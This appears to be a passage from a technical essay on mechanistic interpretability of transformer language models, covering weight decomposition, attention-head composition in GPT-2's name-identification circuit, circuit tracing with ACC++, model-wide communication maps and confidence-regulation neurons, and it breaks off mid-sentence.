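If ignoring later computations causes the problem, one solution is to start from the weights, which determine what every component reads and writes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads an activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes its result along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't cover, and training keeps it small. The method allows for superposition because there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

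Many different sums would give the same matrix. The method looks for one in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece's importance is $g$, multiplying the piece by any number $m$ between $g$ and 1 should have little effect on the model's output. The researchers train the pieces to pass this test both for random values of $m$ and for values that an optimiser chooses to disrupt the output as much as possible.

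Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once isn't enough, because two pieces might cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the answer unchanged, but removing only one would change it. A decomposition could also pass by having a special piece for every training example. Each example would then need only one piece, and the result wouldn't show how the model works. The test prevents this by turning some of the supposedly unimportant pieces back on, which would spoil the output if each piece had been made for a single example.

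A method like this should leave out information that nothing reads. For example, in the two-number network without reader B, removing the weights that write $x_2$ into the activation would not change the output, so those weights would have zero importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 remained in use, and each token position needed 205 of them on average. With every piece included, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that had some importance for the input, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached about 12% of the way through training. The selected pieces therefore capture much of the model's behaviour but leave out a good deal.

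When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used almost all the extra entries, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. A method that finds parts of the model should give a stable number, though this doesn't prove that these are the right parts. The pieces also gave a better balance between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

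The researchers also edited the model using one piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it wrote to so that it strongly promoted the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A standard fine-tuning method did this with fewer side effects than this edit when it had 947 examples. The researchers also say they chose an unusually favourable case, but the edit worked roughly as their description of the piece predicted.

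The main weakness is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces strongly affect the output. An optimiser searching for a damaging combination shifted the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 in 20 steps and 40.2 in 320. Because an optimiser can exploit small, random interactions that would otherwise rarely matter, the researchers don't expect perfect robustness, but they don't know how much is enough. In one case, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >" when all the others were absent, but they failed completely once the optimiser could bring the others back.

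An analyst also can't tell from the weights alone what a piece is about. If a unit separates one class of inputs from another, the analyst has to look at the inputs to learn what the classes are. Bushnaq and colleagues use the weights to find the pieces, then label each one by the text on which it matters.

The parts found in the attention layers did not match individual heads. Most of the parts examined in the query and key matrices had weights in every head of the layer. One pair of parts directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the pair's contribution destroyed that pattern in all of those heads.

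## How one attention head signals to another

The weights also determine how one attention head can affect a later one. It can do so through the later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these routes query, key and value composition.

### Queries, keys and values

Before the normalising step, the score that a head gives to position $j$ when it reads for position $i$ is

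$$s_{ij} = h_i^{\top}\, \Omega\, h_j, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys. Suppose an earlier head has added a vector $w$ to the stream.

In query composition, $w$ is at position $i$, the position the later head attends from. The score for every position $j$ changes by $w^{\top} \Omega h_j$. These changes differ between positions, so the later head may attend to a different position.

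In key composition, $w$ is at one of the positions the later head might attend to. It changes only that position's score, by $h_i^{\top} \Omega w$, which makes the head more or less likely to attend there.

In value composition, $w$ is also at position $j$, but it changes what the later head copies from there. If the attention weight stays the same, the head's output changes by $A_{ij} W_O W_V w$. A single vector at position $j$ can affect both the key and the value.

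Elhage and colleagues describe the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights as "virtual weights", because it acts like a direct connection between the two. Their composition score measures how large this product is, relative to the matrices that make it up:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's $W_O W_V$. The reading matrix $W_2$ is $\Omega^{\top}$ for queries, $\Omega$ for keys, and the later head's $W_O W_V$ for values. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

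For example, if a writer only writes along (1, 0) and a reader only reads along (0.6, 0.8), both vectors have length one, so the score is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A reader with weights (1, 0) would score 1, and one with weights (0, 1) would score 0 because everything the writer adds would lie in its null space.

The score ignores sign and size. A reader with weights (−0.6, 0.8) also scores 0.6, although it receives the same number with the opposite sign, and multiplying either matrix by ten doesn't change the score. The score also doesn't depend on whether the writer is ever active on real text. So a high score identifies a possible channel, but not what information passes through it.

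### How GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name

The Mary and John circuit contains examples of all three routes. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the output with path patching and found 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
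2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and receive this signal through their values. They write a signal of their own at "to".
3. Name-mover heads, also working at "to", receive the inhibition signal through their queries, which lowers their attention to "John".
4. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

A parallel path uses key composition. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". An induction head looks for the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. At the second "John", it attends to "went" because the key for "went" now contains information about the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the induction head's output both as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is repeated.

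The evidence for the name movers is particularly good. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues also checked that these heads copy whatever they attend to. They multiplied the stream at a name's position by each head's $W_O W_V$ and converted the result into scores for the next token. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

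But the circuit is only part of the mechanism. When the experimenters removed the name movers, backup heads started doing the same job. The study focused on attention heads, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### Finding the channels in the weights

Path patching had already shown which heads affect one another, so Merullo and colleagues could check whether the composition score identified the same pairs. It mostly did not, since pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

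A rough calculation shows how a real channel can barely change the overall score. Suppose a writer and a reader each use 64 random directions of equal strength in the 768-dimensional stream. Their score would be about 0.036. If one of the writer's directions exactly matched one of the reader's, the score would rise only to about 0.039. Scored separately against the same reader, the matching direction would get 0.125, while the writer's other directions would stay near 0.036.

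Merullo and colleagues separated the directions with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

When $W$ is a head's $W_O W_V$, each part reads the stream along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. Each part is "rank-one", meaning its output always lies along a single line. The $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 parts.

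The channels were much clearer in the heads' separate parts. When name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) was the reader, one part of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. The other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 reached the inhibition heads mainly through two of its parts.

To test whether the model used these channels, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but deleting that part of head 7.3 had little effect.

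Keeping only the highest-scoring part of every inhibition head reduced the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the part with the largest $\sigma_k$, which each head writes most strongly, reduced it to 0.04. The name mover therefore did not rely on the inhibition heads' strongest outputs, much as V2 did not follow V1's largest fluctuations.

The method found no comparable channel for key composition. When Merullo and colleagues paired previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5, no part stood out. A plausible reason is that the induction head has to recognise which of thousands of tokens came earlier, and a single direction cannot distinguish that many, although it can signal one of two positions. The failure may therefore be due to what this pair of heads does rather than to key composition in general, but Merullo and colleagues tested only one example of each route.

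The part with the highest score for name mover 9.9 came from head 8.3, which Wang and colleagues had not included in their circuit. Deleting this part changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so the connection is strong in the weights but the model barely uses it on this task. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would make sensible continuations. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to "book", compared with about 5% when the verb didn't fit the noun. Adding a large multiple of head 8.3's output direction raised the name mover's attention to the same words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent.

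### One direction that switches the position

Each part writes along a single line, so its output can vary only by a number, which may be positive or negative. To test this number's effect, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with chosen multiples of the part's direction. They used 200 prompts, half with the repeated name first in the opening clause and half with it second.

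For head 8.10, moving the multiple in one direction made the name mover attend less to the first name, and moving it in the other direction made the name mover attend less to the second. This happened regardless of which name was repeated, so reducing attention to the first name improved the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and worsened it when the repeated name came second. Random heads and unrelated parts did not have this effect.

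The inserted vector came from the model's weights, so it contained no information about "Mary", "John" or anything else in the prompt. The signal therefore only has to distinguish two positions, not identify a name, because the name mover can read the names at those positions.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that experiments like this can make a subspace look more important than it is, because changing the subspace can alter the output through a route the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the inhibition subspaces between pairs of nearly identical prompts and checked the model's final answer. On average, the patch removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' scores, and the answer switched in 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimised to have the largest effect removed 111.5% of the gap and switched 45.1% of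 answers. The natural channel therefore did nearly as well, though neither switched most answers.

Pythia-160M has a related channel. Path patching identified one inhibition head, which affected a name mover mainly through a single part. Adding the fully trained version of that part to earlier training checkpoints strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition.

### Lists with more than two items

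Merullo and colleagues next tested whether the same channel could select from longer lists. In their Laundry List task, a prompt lists 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object. GPT-2 small gets much worse at this as the list grows, and tends to choose the last object whether or not it is right.

Scaling a single part could move the name mover's attention to the first or last object, but not to every object in between. A simplified model explains why. Suppose the keys of three objects have values −1, 0 and 1 along the direction the name mover uses, and the inhibition signal is a number $\alpha$. The signal then adds $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$ to the three scores, so the third object gains most when $\alpha$ is positive and the first gains most when it is negative. No value of $\alpha$ favours the middle object. With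 a second dimension, the three keys could lie on a circle, and a query pointing towards any one of them would favour that object.

When the researchers varied three parts at once, the name mover could attend to each object in a short list. The three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. Adding objects narrowed the regions for the middle positions, and with about nine or ten objects they began to break up.

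The team then set the three parts to a region suited to the correct answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The experimenters had to know the correct position to choose the region, so the model couldn't use this method by itself. But the result suggests that some of the model's errors occur because it doesn't send the right signal, and that longer lists are also harder because the channel can distinguish only a limited number of positions.

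According to this explanation, the model could represent every object correctly and still fail because the name mover doesn't receive a clear enough signal about which one to copy. A list of object features would not obviously predict this error.

### Signals that cause attention

The composition score depends only on weights, so it gives the same answer for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked instead for the directions a head uses on a particular input. They applied the singular value decomposition to $\Omega$, which breaks each attention score into 64 terms:

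$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (h_i^{\top} u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^{\top} h_j)$$

Each term multiplies what the reading position contains along $u_k$ by what the other position contains along $v_k$, so it is large only if both are present. Franco and Crovella found that when a head attended strongly to one token, usually 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three, accounted for most of the score, while the rest roughly cancelled out.

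The number of terms matched each head's function. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one, which makes sense if it only has to detect that two tokens are adjacent. Inhibition head 8.6 regularly used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens. Attention scores also had few important terms on ordinary text unrelated to the name task.

Training might produce this pattern because, among matrices of a fixed size, the one that scores a particular pair of vectors highest has a single component aligned with both. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that these singular directions match features in the stream. However, if a head needs to recognise features that are not at right angles, several of its singular directions will mix them.

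In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) turned the idea into a precise problem. When a head attends from one token to another, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. The causal signal is what those components wrote to the subspace. Franco and Crovella call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

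An attention weight is hard to divide among its causes because it depends on the scores of all the other positions. Franco and Crovella replaced the weight with a simpler quantity, the score for the chosen position minus the average score for the others. This difference is linear, so it can be split exactly among earlier components, but it can also credit signals that hardly matter.

Suppose three positions have scores of 6, 5 and −4. After normalisation, the first gets about 73% of the attention and the third almost none. A signal that lowers the third score by 20 barely changes these shares, but it increases the simplified measure from 5.5 to 15.5, so ACC would treat it as a major cause.

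### Tracing a single prompt with ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this problem in a method called ACC++. It also defines signals more narrowly. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction of the later head's $\Omega$. If component $c$ writes $o_c$ at the reading position, the candidate for direction $k$ is

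$$(u_k^{\top} o_c)\, u_k$$

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 comes after 118 components, which are the embedding and the 117 heads and MLPs in earlier layers. With 64 directions per component, there are 7,552 candidates at the reading position. A similar calculation with $v_k$ gives the candidates that act through the keys.

To explain why a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ does the following:

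1. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the actual attention weight, including the effect of competition from other tokens.
2. It removes the candidate with the largest contribution from the head's input and recalculates the weight.
3. It keeps removing candidates, in order, until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. It records the removed candidates as the causal signals, then repeats the process for any earlier heads that wrote them.

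The threshold depends on how many tokens the head could attend to. For the name task, it was 2.5 times an equal share of attention, or about 16% with 16 tokens. The first step uses integrated gradients, which add up a candidate's effect as all the scores grow from zero to their real values. Because the method removes candidates greedily, it finds a small sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest.

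The method needs only one run of the model, with no replacement network or second prompt. On the name task, it produced much smaller circuits than ACC:

| Model | Connections found by ACC | Connections found by ACC++ | Signals counted as interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The circuits overlapped with those from earlier studies about as much as ACC's did. Most signals used a single direction. Removing the signals barely changed the residual stream as a whole, but it affected performance on the name task more than removing random ones did.

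The last column is based on a fairly weak test. One language model wrote a short label for each signal after seeing the 40 passages where the signal was strongest. Another then judged whether the label fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if its label fitted the strongest passages significantly more often than the random ones. A label could pass and still be too broad, or describe the signal's usual context without explaining its effect.

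ACC++ can fill some of the gaps left by graphs that treat attention as fixed. When Gemma 2 2B completed "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", ACC++ identified a signal that the layer 17 MLP wrote at "is". This signal caused a head in the next layer to attend to "Dallas" and retrieve "Austin". But ACC++ does not trace why an MLP, such as the one in layer 17, wrote a signal. Its threshold is also a rule of thumb, and lowering it produces larger circuits.

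The method also showed that the same heads can exchange different signals. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals partly grouped by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this is a small sample of four languages. A diagram showing only which heads were connected would not have shown these differences.

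### A feature, an instruction or both?

Franco and colleagues also examined the signal that switches positions, using ACC++ to trace GPT-2 small's circuits on 3,000 name prompts. The circuits split cleanly by whether the repeated name came first or second. Name mover head 9.9 was part of both circuits, but the signals it received at the last word pointed in partly opposite directions.

This signal, like the one for a repeated name, can be described as a feature ("the repeated name came first") or as an instruction ("avoid the first name"). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes it both ways, as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position" and as a signal that detects the order of the names.

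The experiments with head 8.10 don't show whether the signal is better described as a feature or an instruction, because both descriptions predict the same change in attention. The inserted vector gives the name mover false information about the prompt if the signal is a feature, and the wrong instruction if it is an instruction. The ordinary prompts don't distinguish the two either, because the position of the repeated name is always the position to avoid.

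It is also unclear whether the signal lowers the first name's attention score or raises the second's, since either change would favour the second name. The Laundry List results do not distinguish between these options, because a signal that lowers scores most at the start of a list and least at the end would also favour the last object. Measuring attention to words outside the list might help. Lowering one name's score could shift some attention to those words, while raising the other's should draw attention away from them.

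In one trace, the prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the automatic label described as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", and the match caused name mover 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". The label works well as a feature at "Kelly", since Kelly is the second item in a pair. The word "to" is not the second item in anything, so the signal there is easier to understand as a specification of what the name mover should attend to.

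This is only suggestive, because the label came from a language model and many of the passages it was based on were computer code with paired names such as "ballX" and "ballY". When the right name came first, the labels were vaguer and referred to words that complete or repeat a structure.

Prompts where the repeated name is the right answer would give better evidence. For example, the model might correctly answer "John" to "When Mary and John went to the store, John was thirsty, so she gave a drink to". If the inhibition heads still write the signal for a repeated second name, and other components override its effect, that would favour the feature description. If the signal changes to favour "John", then it depends on which name the model should copy, as an instruction would.

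Researchers could also look for other components that read the same direction. If one used it to avoid the repeated name and another used it to find that name, describing the direction as information about the input would explain more than describing it as a single instruction. Merullo and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, inhibition heads are mostly active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. This fits the instruction description, but it doesn't show how every component that reads the signal uses it.

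In a third experiment, we could edit $\Omega$ in name mover 9.9, which reads the signal, to reverse its response along this direction. The inhibition heads would still write the same signal for the same prompts, so we would still describe it as the same feature. But the signal would now make 9.9 attend to the name it used to avoid.

The two descriptions are compatible because one concerns what causes the signal and the other concerns its effect on a particular downstream unit. On current evidence, it is reasonable to use both.

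## A chart of every possible channel in a model

The experiments on the Mary and John circuit started from a behaviour and worked back to the heads responsible for it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang applies the composition score to every pair of components in which one could affect the other, without first choosing a behaviour. The components include heads, individual MLP neurons, the embeddings that start the stream and the final matrix that turns the stream into next-token scores. On one consumer graphics card, scoring all 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds, and scoring all 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B takes 11 minutes.

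### What counts as coupled

To interpret a score, one has to know what two unrelated components would score. The squared score can be written as

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies along its $k$-th direction, $q_l$ is the same share for the writer's $l$-th direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two. The shares add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Now suppose the writer's directions point at random. The squared cosines between any direction and the $d$ axes of the stream add up to 1, so for a random direction each of them averages $1/d$. It follows that

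$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

for any distribution of strengths. In GPT-2 small, 1/768 corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

The spread of scores around this level depends on the pair, and Richard Wang gives an exact formula for it. A pair counts as coupled if its squared score is at least two standard deviations above chance, and as avoidant if it is at least two below. In an avoidant pair, the writer's output overlaps less with what the reader reads than random directions would.

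A coupled pair is statistically unusual but may not be strongly connected. In the earlier example of two components with 64 equally strong directions each, one exact match raised the score only from 0.036 to 0.039. By the same formula, a score of 0.039 is almost eight standard deviations above chance.

The table gives the percentage of head pairs above and below chance for each route.

| Model | Keys: above / below | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
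|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In models with random weights, only 2% to 3% of pairs fall on either side of chance, so the pattern comes from training. Coupling develops first. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of Pythia-160M's pairs were already above chance for keys and none were below. Avoidance mostly appeared later and kept growing. Nobody has explained why avoidance is so common for values.

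Most pairs in a trained model score far from chance, so a score above chance does little to identify the important ones. This may partly explain why Merullo and colleagues found that pairs known to interact did not reliably outscore random pairs.

Single neurons show a clearer contrast. The score for two neurons is the absolute cosine between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs, 78,861 score above 0.23, whereas chance would produce practically none. The 2,066 pairs above 0.5 also have more strongly correlated activations on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

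Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, compared the direction that activates each neuron with the direction it writes, keeping the sign, which the score ignores. In their 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons wrote partly against the direction that activated them, compared with half before training. This fits the hints of cancellation that Elhage and colleagues saw. Most of these neurons acted through neurons in later layers, and few visibly affected the next-token scores.

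### Removing a community of heads

Richard Wang picks out exceptional connections by comparing each head pair with others of the same type and the same number of layers apart. Of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small, 1,051 stand out. A standard algorithm then groups the heads into five communities, whose members have more connections with one another than expected from each head's total number of connections.

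One community has 30 heads, including the five that behave most like induction heads and two of the three name movers. Previous-token head 4.11 is the strongest writer to the keys of all five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no single part of 4.11 that stood out when they paired it with induction head 5.5. The two results are compatible because the overall score adds up all directions, so it can detect a channel spread over many of them.

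To test whether this community is responsible for copying, Richard Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that copies can predict the repeat but not the first block. GPT-2 small's average loss was 12.61 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms) on the first block and 0.21 on the second, so copying reduced the loss by 12.40 nats. Fixing the outputs of the community's 30 heads at their average values changed the two losses to 12.41 and 11.76, which removed 94.7% of that reduction. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with equal numbers in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

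The random sets contained none of the five induction heads, so they are a weak baseline. But fixing only the community's other 25 heads still removed 72.9% of the benefit, compared with 2.8% for matched random sets. Some of the 25 may be weaker induction heads, since the cutoff at five is arbitrary.

Those 25 heads also show that ablating one component at a time can be misleading. Fixing head 4.11 alone removed 1.9% of the benefit and fixing the other 24 removed 13.5%, but fixing all 25 together removed 72.9%. Head 4.11 and the other 24 apparently compensate for each other, so someone who tested only 4.11 might have concluded that its strong connections to the induction heads did nothing.

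Fixing a head's output blocks everything it sends, so this experiment tests the group as a whole, not the particular connections within it. Dense internal connections alone don't make the group a module, because a module also needs a narrow interface with the rest of the network.

A second experiment tested the scores more directly by fixing the 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) with the strongest coupling to the five induction heads. This removed 19.5% of the benefit from copying, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Fixing only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so the contribution is spread across many neurons.

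Results in other models were mixed. In GPT-2 medium, fixing a 47-head community removed 93.4% of the benefit, while fixing the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% and fixing random sets removed 2.0%. In GPT-Neo-125M, fixing random heads from outside the community removed 63.5%, so the model is too fragile for a useful comparison. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 97.1% for the community and 2.9% for equally many outside heads, but this community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the result doesn't narrow down the mechanism very far.

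### Two directions that copying depends on

Richard Wang uses the same scores to look for directions that many components share. For any direction $v$ in the stream, he adds up its squared scores with the embedding matrix, the output matrix, and all the matrices through which heads read and write. He takes the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals as candidates. Because induction depends on position, he then selects the two candidates that carry the most information about position relative to information about which token is present.

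If $V$ is a matrix with these two directions as columns, the experiment replaces the stream $h$ with

$$h - VV^{\top}h$$

before every layer and before the final output. In models from the Pythia family, which have no matrix of position embeddings, the selection relies on activations recorded on random tokens. The method therefore uses only weights in the GPT-2 models.

The table compares this subspace with two others. One contains the two directions of greatest variance in the activations, and the other contains the two main directions of the position matrix. Each cell gives the share of the benefit from copying that was lost by deleting the subspace, followed by the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

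| Model | Selected subspace | Greatest variance | Main position directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 31.3%, +0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 2.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 2.0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 32.1%, +4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 87.9%, +6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 68.1%, +9.3 |

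Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the benefit, but this is a weak control. The selected directions are among the ones the model's components use most, so deleting them was always likely to do more damage than deleting random ones.

The increased loss on ordinary text is the main reason to doubt that the subspace is specific to copying. A model that gave equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. An increase of 9.7 nats therefore leaves Pythia-2.8B about as bad as guessing, or worse, so it has lost nearly all its abilities along with copying. In the same model, deleting the main position directions removed slightly more of the benefit and raised the loss on ordinary text by less.

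The evidence is better in the GPT-2 models. There, deleting the directions of greatest variance removed about as much of the benefit as deleting the two selected directions, but did much more damage to ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, deleting the selected directions barely changed the loss on the first random block (12.56 to 12.84) but raised the loss on the repeat from 0.25 to 11.89. Fixing the 30-head community removed slightly more of the benefit and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 for deleting the two directions. The two directions matter a great deal for copying, but most of that 1.6 probably comes from damage to something else, so calling them a copying channel would be an overstatement.

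### Permitted channels and actual signals

Richard Wang describes the map as charting "potential connectivity, not traffic". A high score shows that a channel exists, but the model may hardly use it, as with head 8.3's connection to name mover 9.9 on the name task.

Some connections exist only because the stream represents more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model that represented five features in two dimensions, each feature had a dot product of 0.31 with each neighbour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these dot products are also weights that connect each feature to its neighbours' outputs. These connections don't help the model, and they call them interference weights.

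A signal can pass along a strong connection and still have almost no effect on the output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a clear case of this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the next-token scores promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is active whenever "IN" appears, but the effects of other paths usually outweigh it.

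Turner and colleagues estimated how much each connection between tokens, features and outputs changed the model's predictions. Measuring whether a connection made predictions better or worse took far more computation, so they did this only for selected examples and random samples. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest connections instead did considerably more damage. Large weights can still be informative, however. For example, those of a feature for Chinese text promoted suitable characters.

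The connections in a model's weights can also partly match those active on a given prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examined a feature that responds to forms of the word "all". Two of its strong connections in the weights also appeared in the attribution graph for one prompt, while other connections in the graph depended on the preceding words. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses activations to guide how it splits weight matrices, because the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

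### Carried forward or recomputed

A different approach is to ask what happens to the contents of the stream as a model runs. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, tested whether later layers receive a feature from earlier ones more or less intact or compute it afresh. They recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B on 250,000 tokens and fitted a linear map from the stream at one layer to the stream $k$ layers later, at the same token position:

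$$\hat{h}_{\ell+k} = T h_\ell + b$$

For each feature direction $\phi$ from a sparse autoencoder at the later layer, they then compared the predicted strength $\phi \cdot \hat{h}_{\ell+k}$ with the actual strength $\phi \cdot h_{\ell+k}$ on tokens where the feature was active. A good match suggests that the layers in between carried the feature forward or changed it only linearly. A poor match suggests that those layers computed the feature nonlinearly, just as a later layer in the two-number network would have to do to get the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

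Over short distances, the map explained more than 95% of the variance in many features. Predictions generally got worse with distance, and were worse in later layers even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers replace more of the existing ones. The results at layer 21 don't fit this account, because predictions there were worst from ten layers back and improved from further back.

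They also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions take part in linear transport. If $\rho_i^2$ is the share of variance that a linear map can predict along the $i$-th direction, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, the estimate is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(\rho_i^2\right)^2}$$

For predictions at layer 10, the formula gave 2,198 dimensions from one layer back, 1,453 from seven and 1,291 from ten. These figures measure how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not how high it is. The formula would give 100 if 100 directions were perfectly predictable and the rest not at all, but 2,304 if all 2,304 directions were only 10% predictable.

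The experimenters also replaced the activations at five positions in each 256-token sequence with the predicted ones. Predictions made from ten layers back raised the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 7.1% as much as setting the activations to zero did. For distances under five layers, the figure was below 1.2%. The linear map preserves much of the information the model uses, although almost any sensible replacement would do better than zeros.

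These results don't rule out the long connections in the communication map, where the typical selected connection between heads in GPT-2 small spans five layers. A head may write to a few directions that later layers don't change, even if most of the stream changes. The study also covers only one model and a selected set of about 5% of the autoencoder's features. Because it compares activations at the same token position, it can miss information that attention brings from other positions. It cannot distinguish a feature that was already present from one that later layers form by adding several earlier ones.

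A model can carry a feature forward without using it. If no component reads or overwrites $x_2$, the residual stream keeps it unchanged from layer to layer, and the linear map will predict it perfectly.

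## Activations that do work without standing for a property of the input

Some activations clearly affect a model's output, but it is hard to name a property of the input that they represent. The loop counter mentioned earlier was hypothetical, but language models contain real examples. These are hard cases for both the view that activations are features and the view that they are messages.

### Neurons that lower confidence

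A few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small have unusually large output weights but barely change any token's score relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, suspected that these neurons were useful indirectly. They found that the neurons write almost entirely along about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and that the final matrix, which turns the stream into next-token scores, maps those directions to nearly zero.

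They affect the output through layer normalisation. Before the final matrix $W$ reads the stream $h$, normalisation divides $h$ by a number $s(h)$ that depends on its overall size. If a neuron adds a vector $w$ that the matrix ignores, so that $Ww = 0$, the scores become

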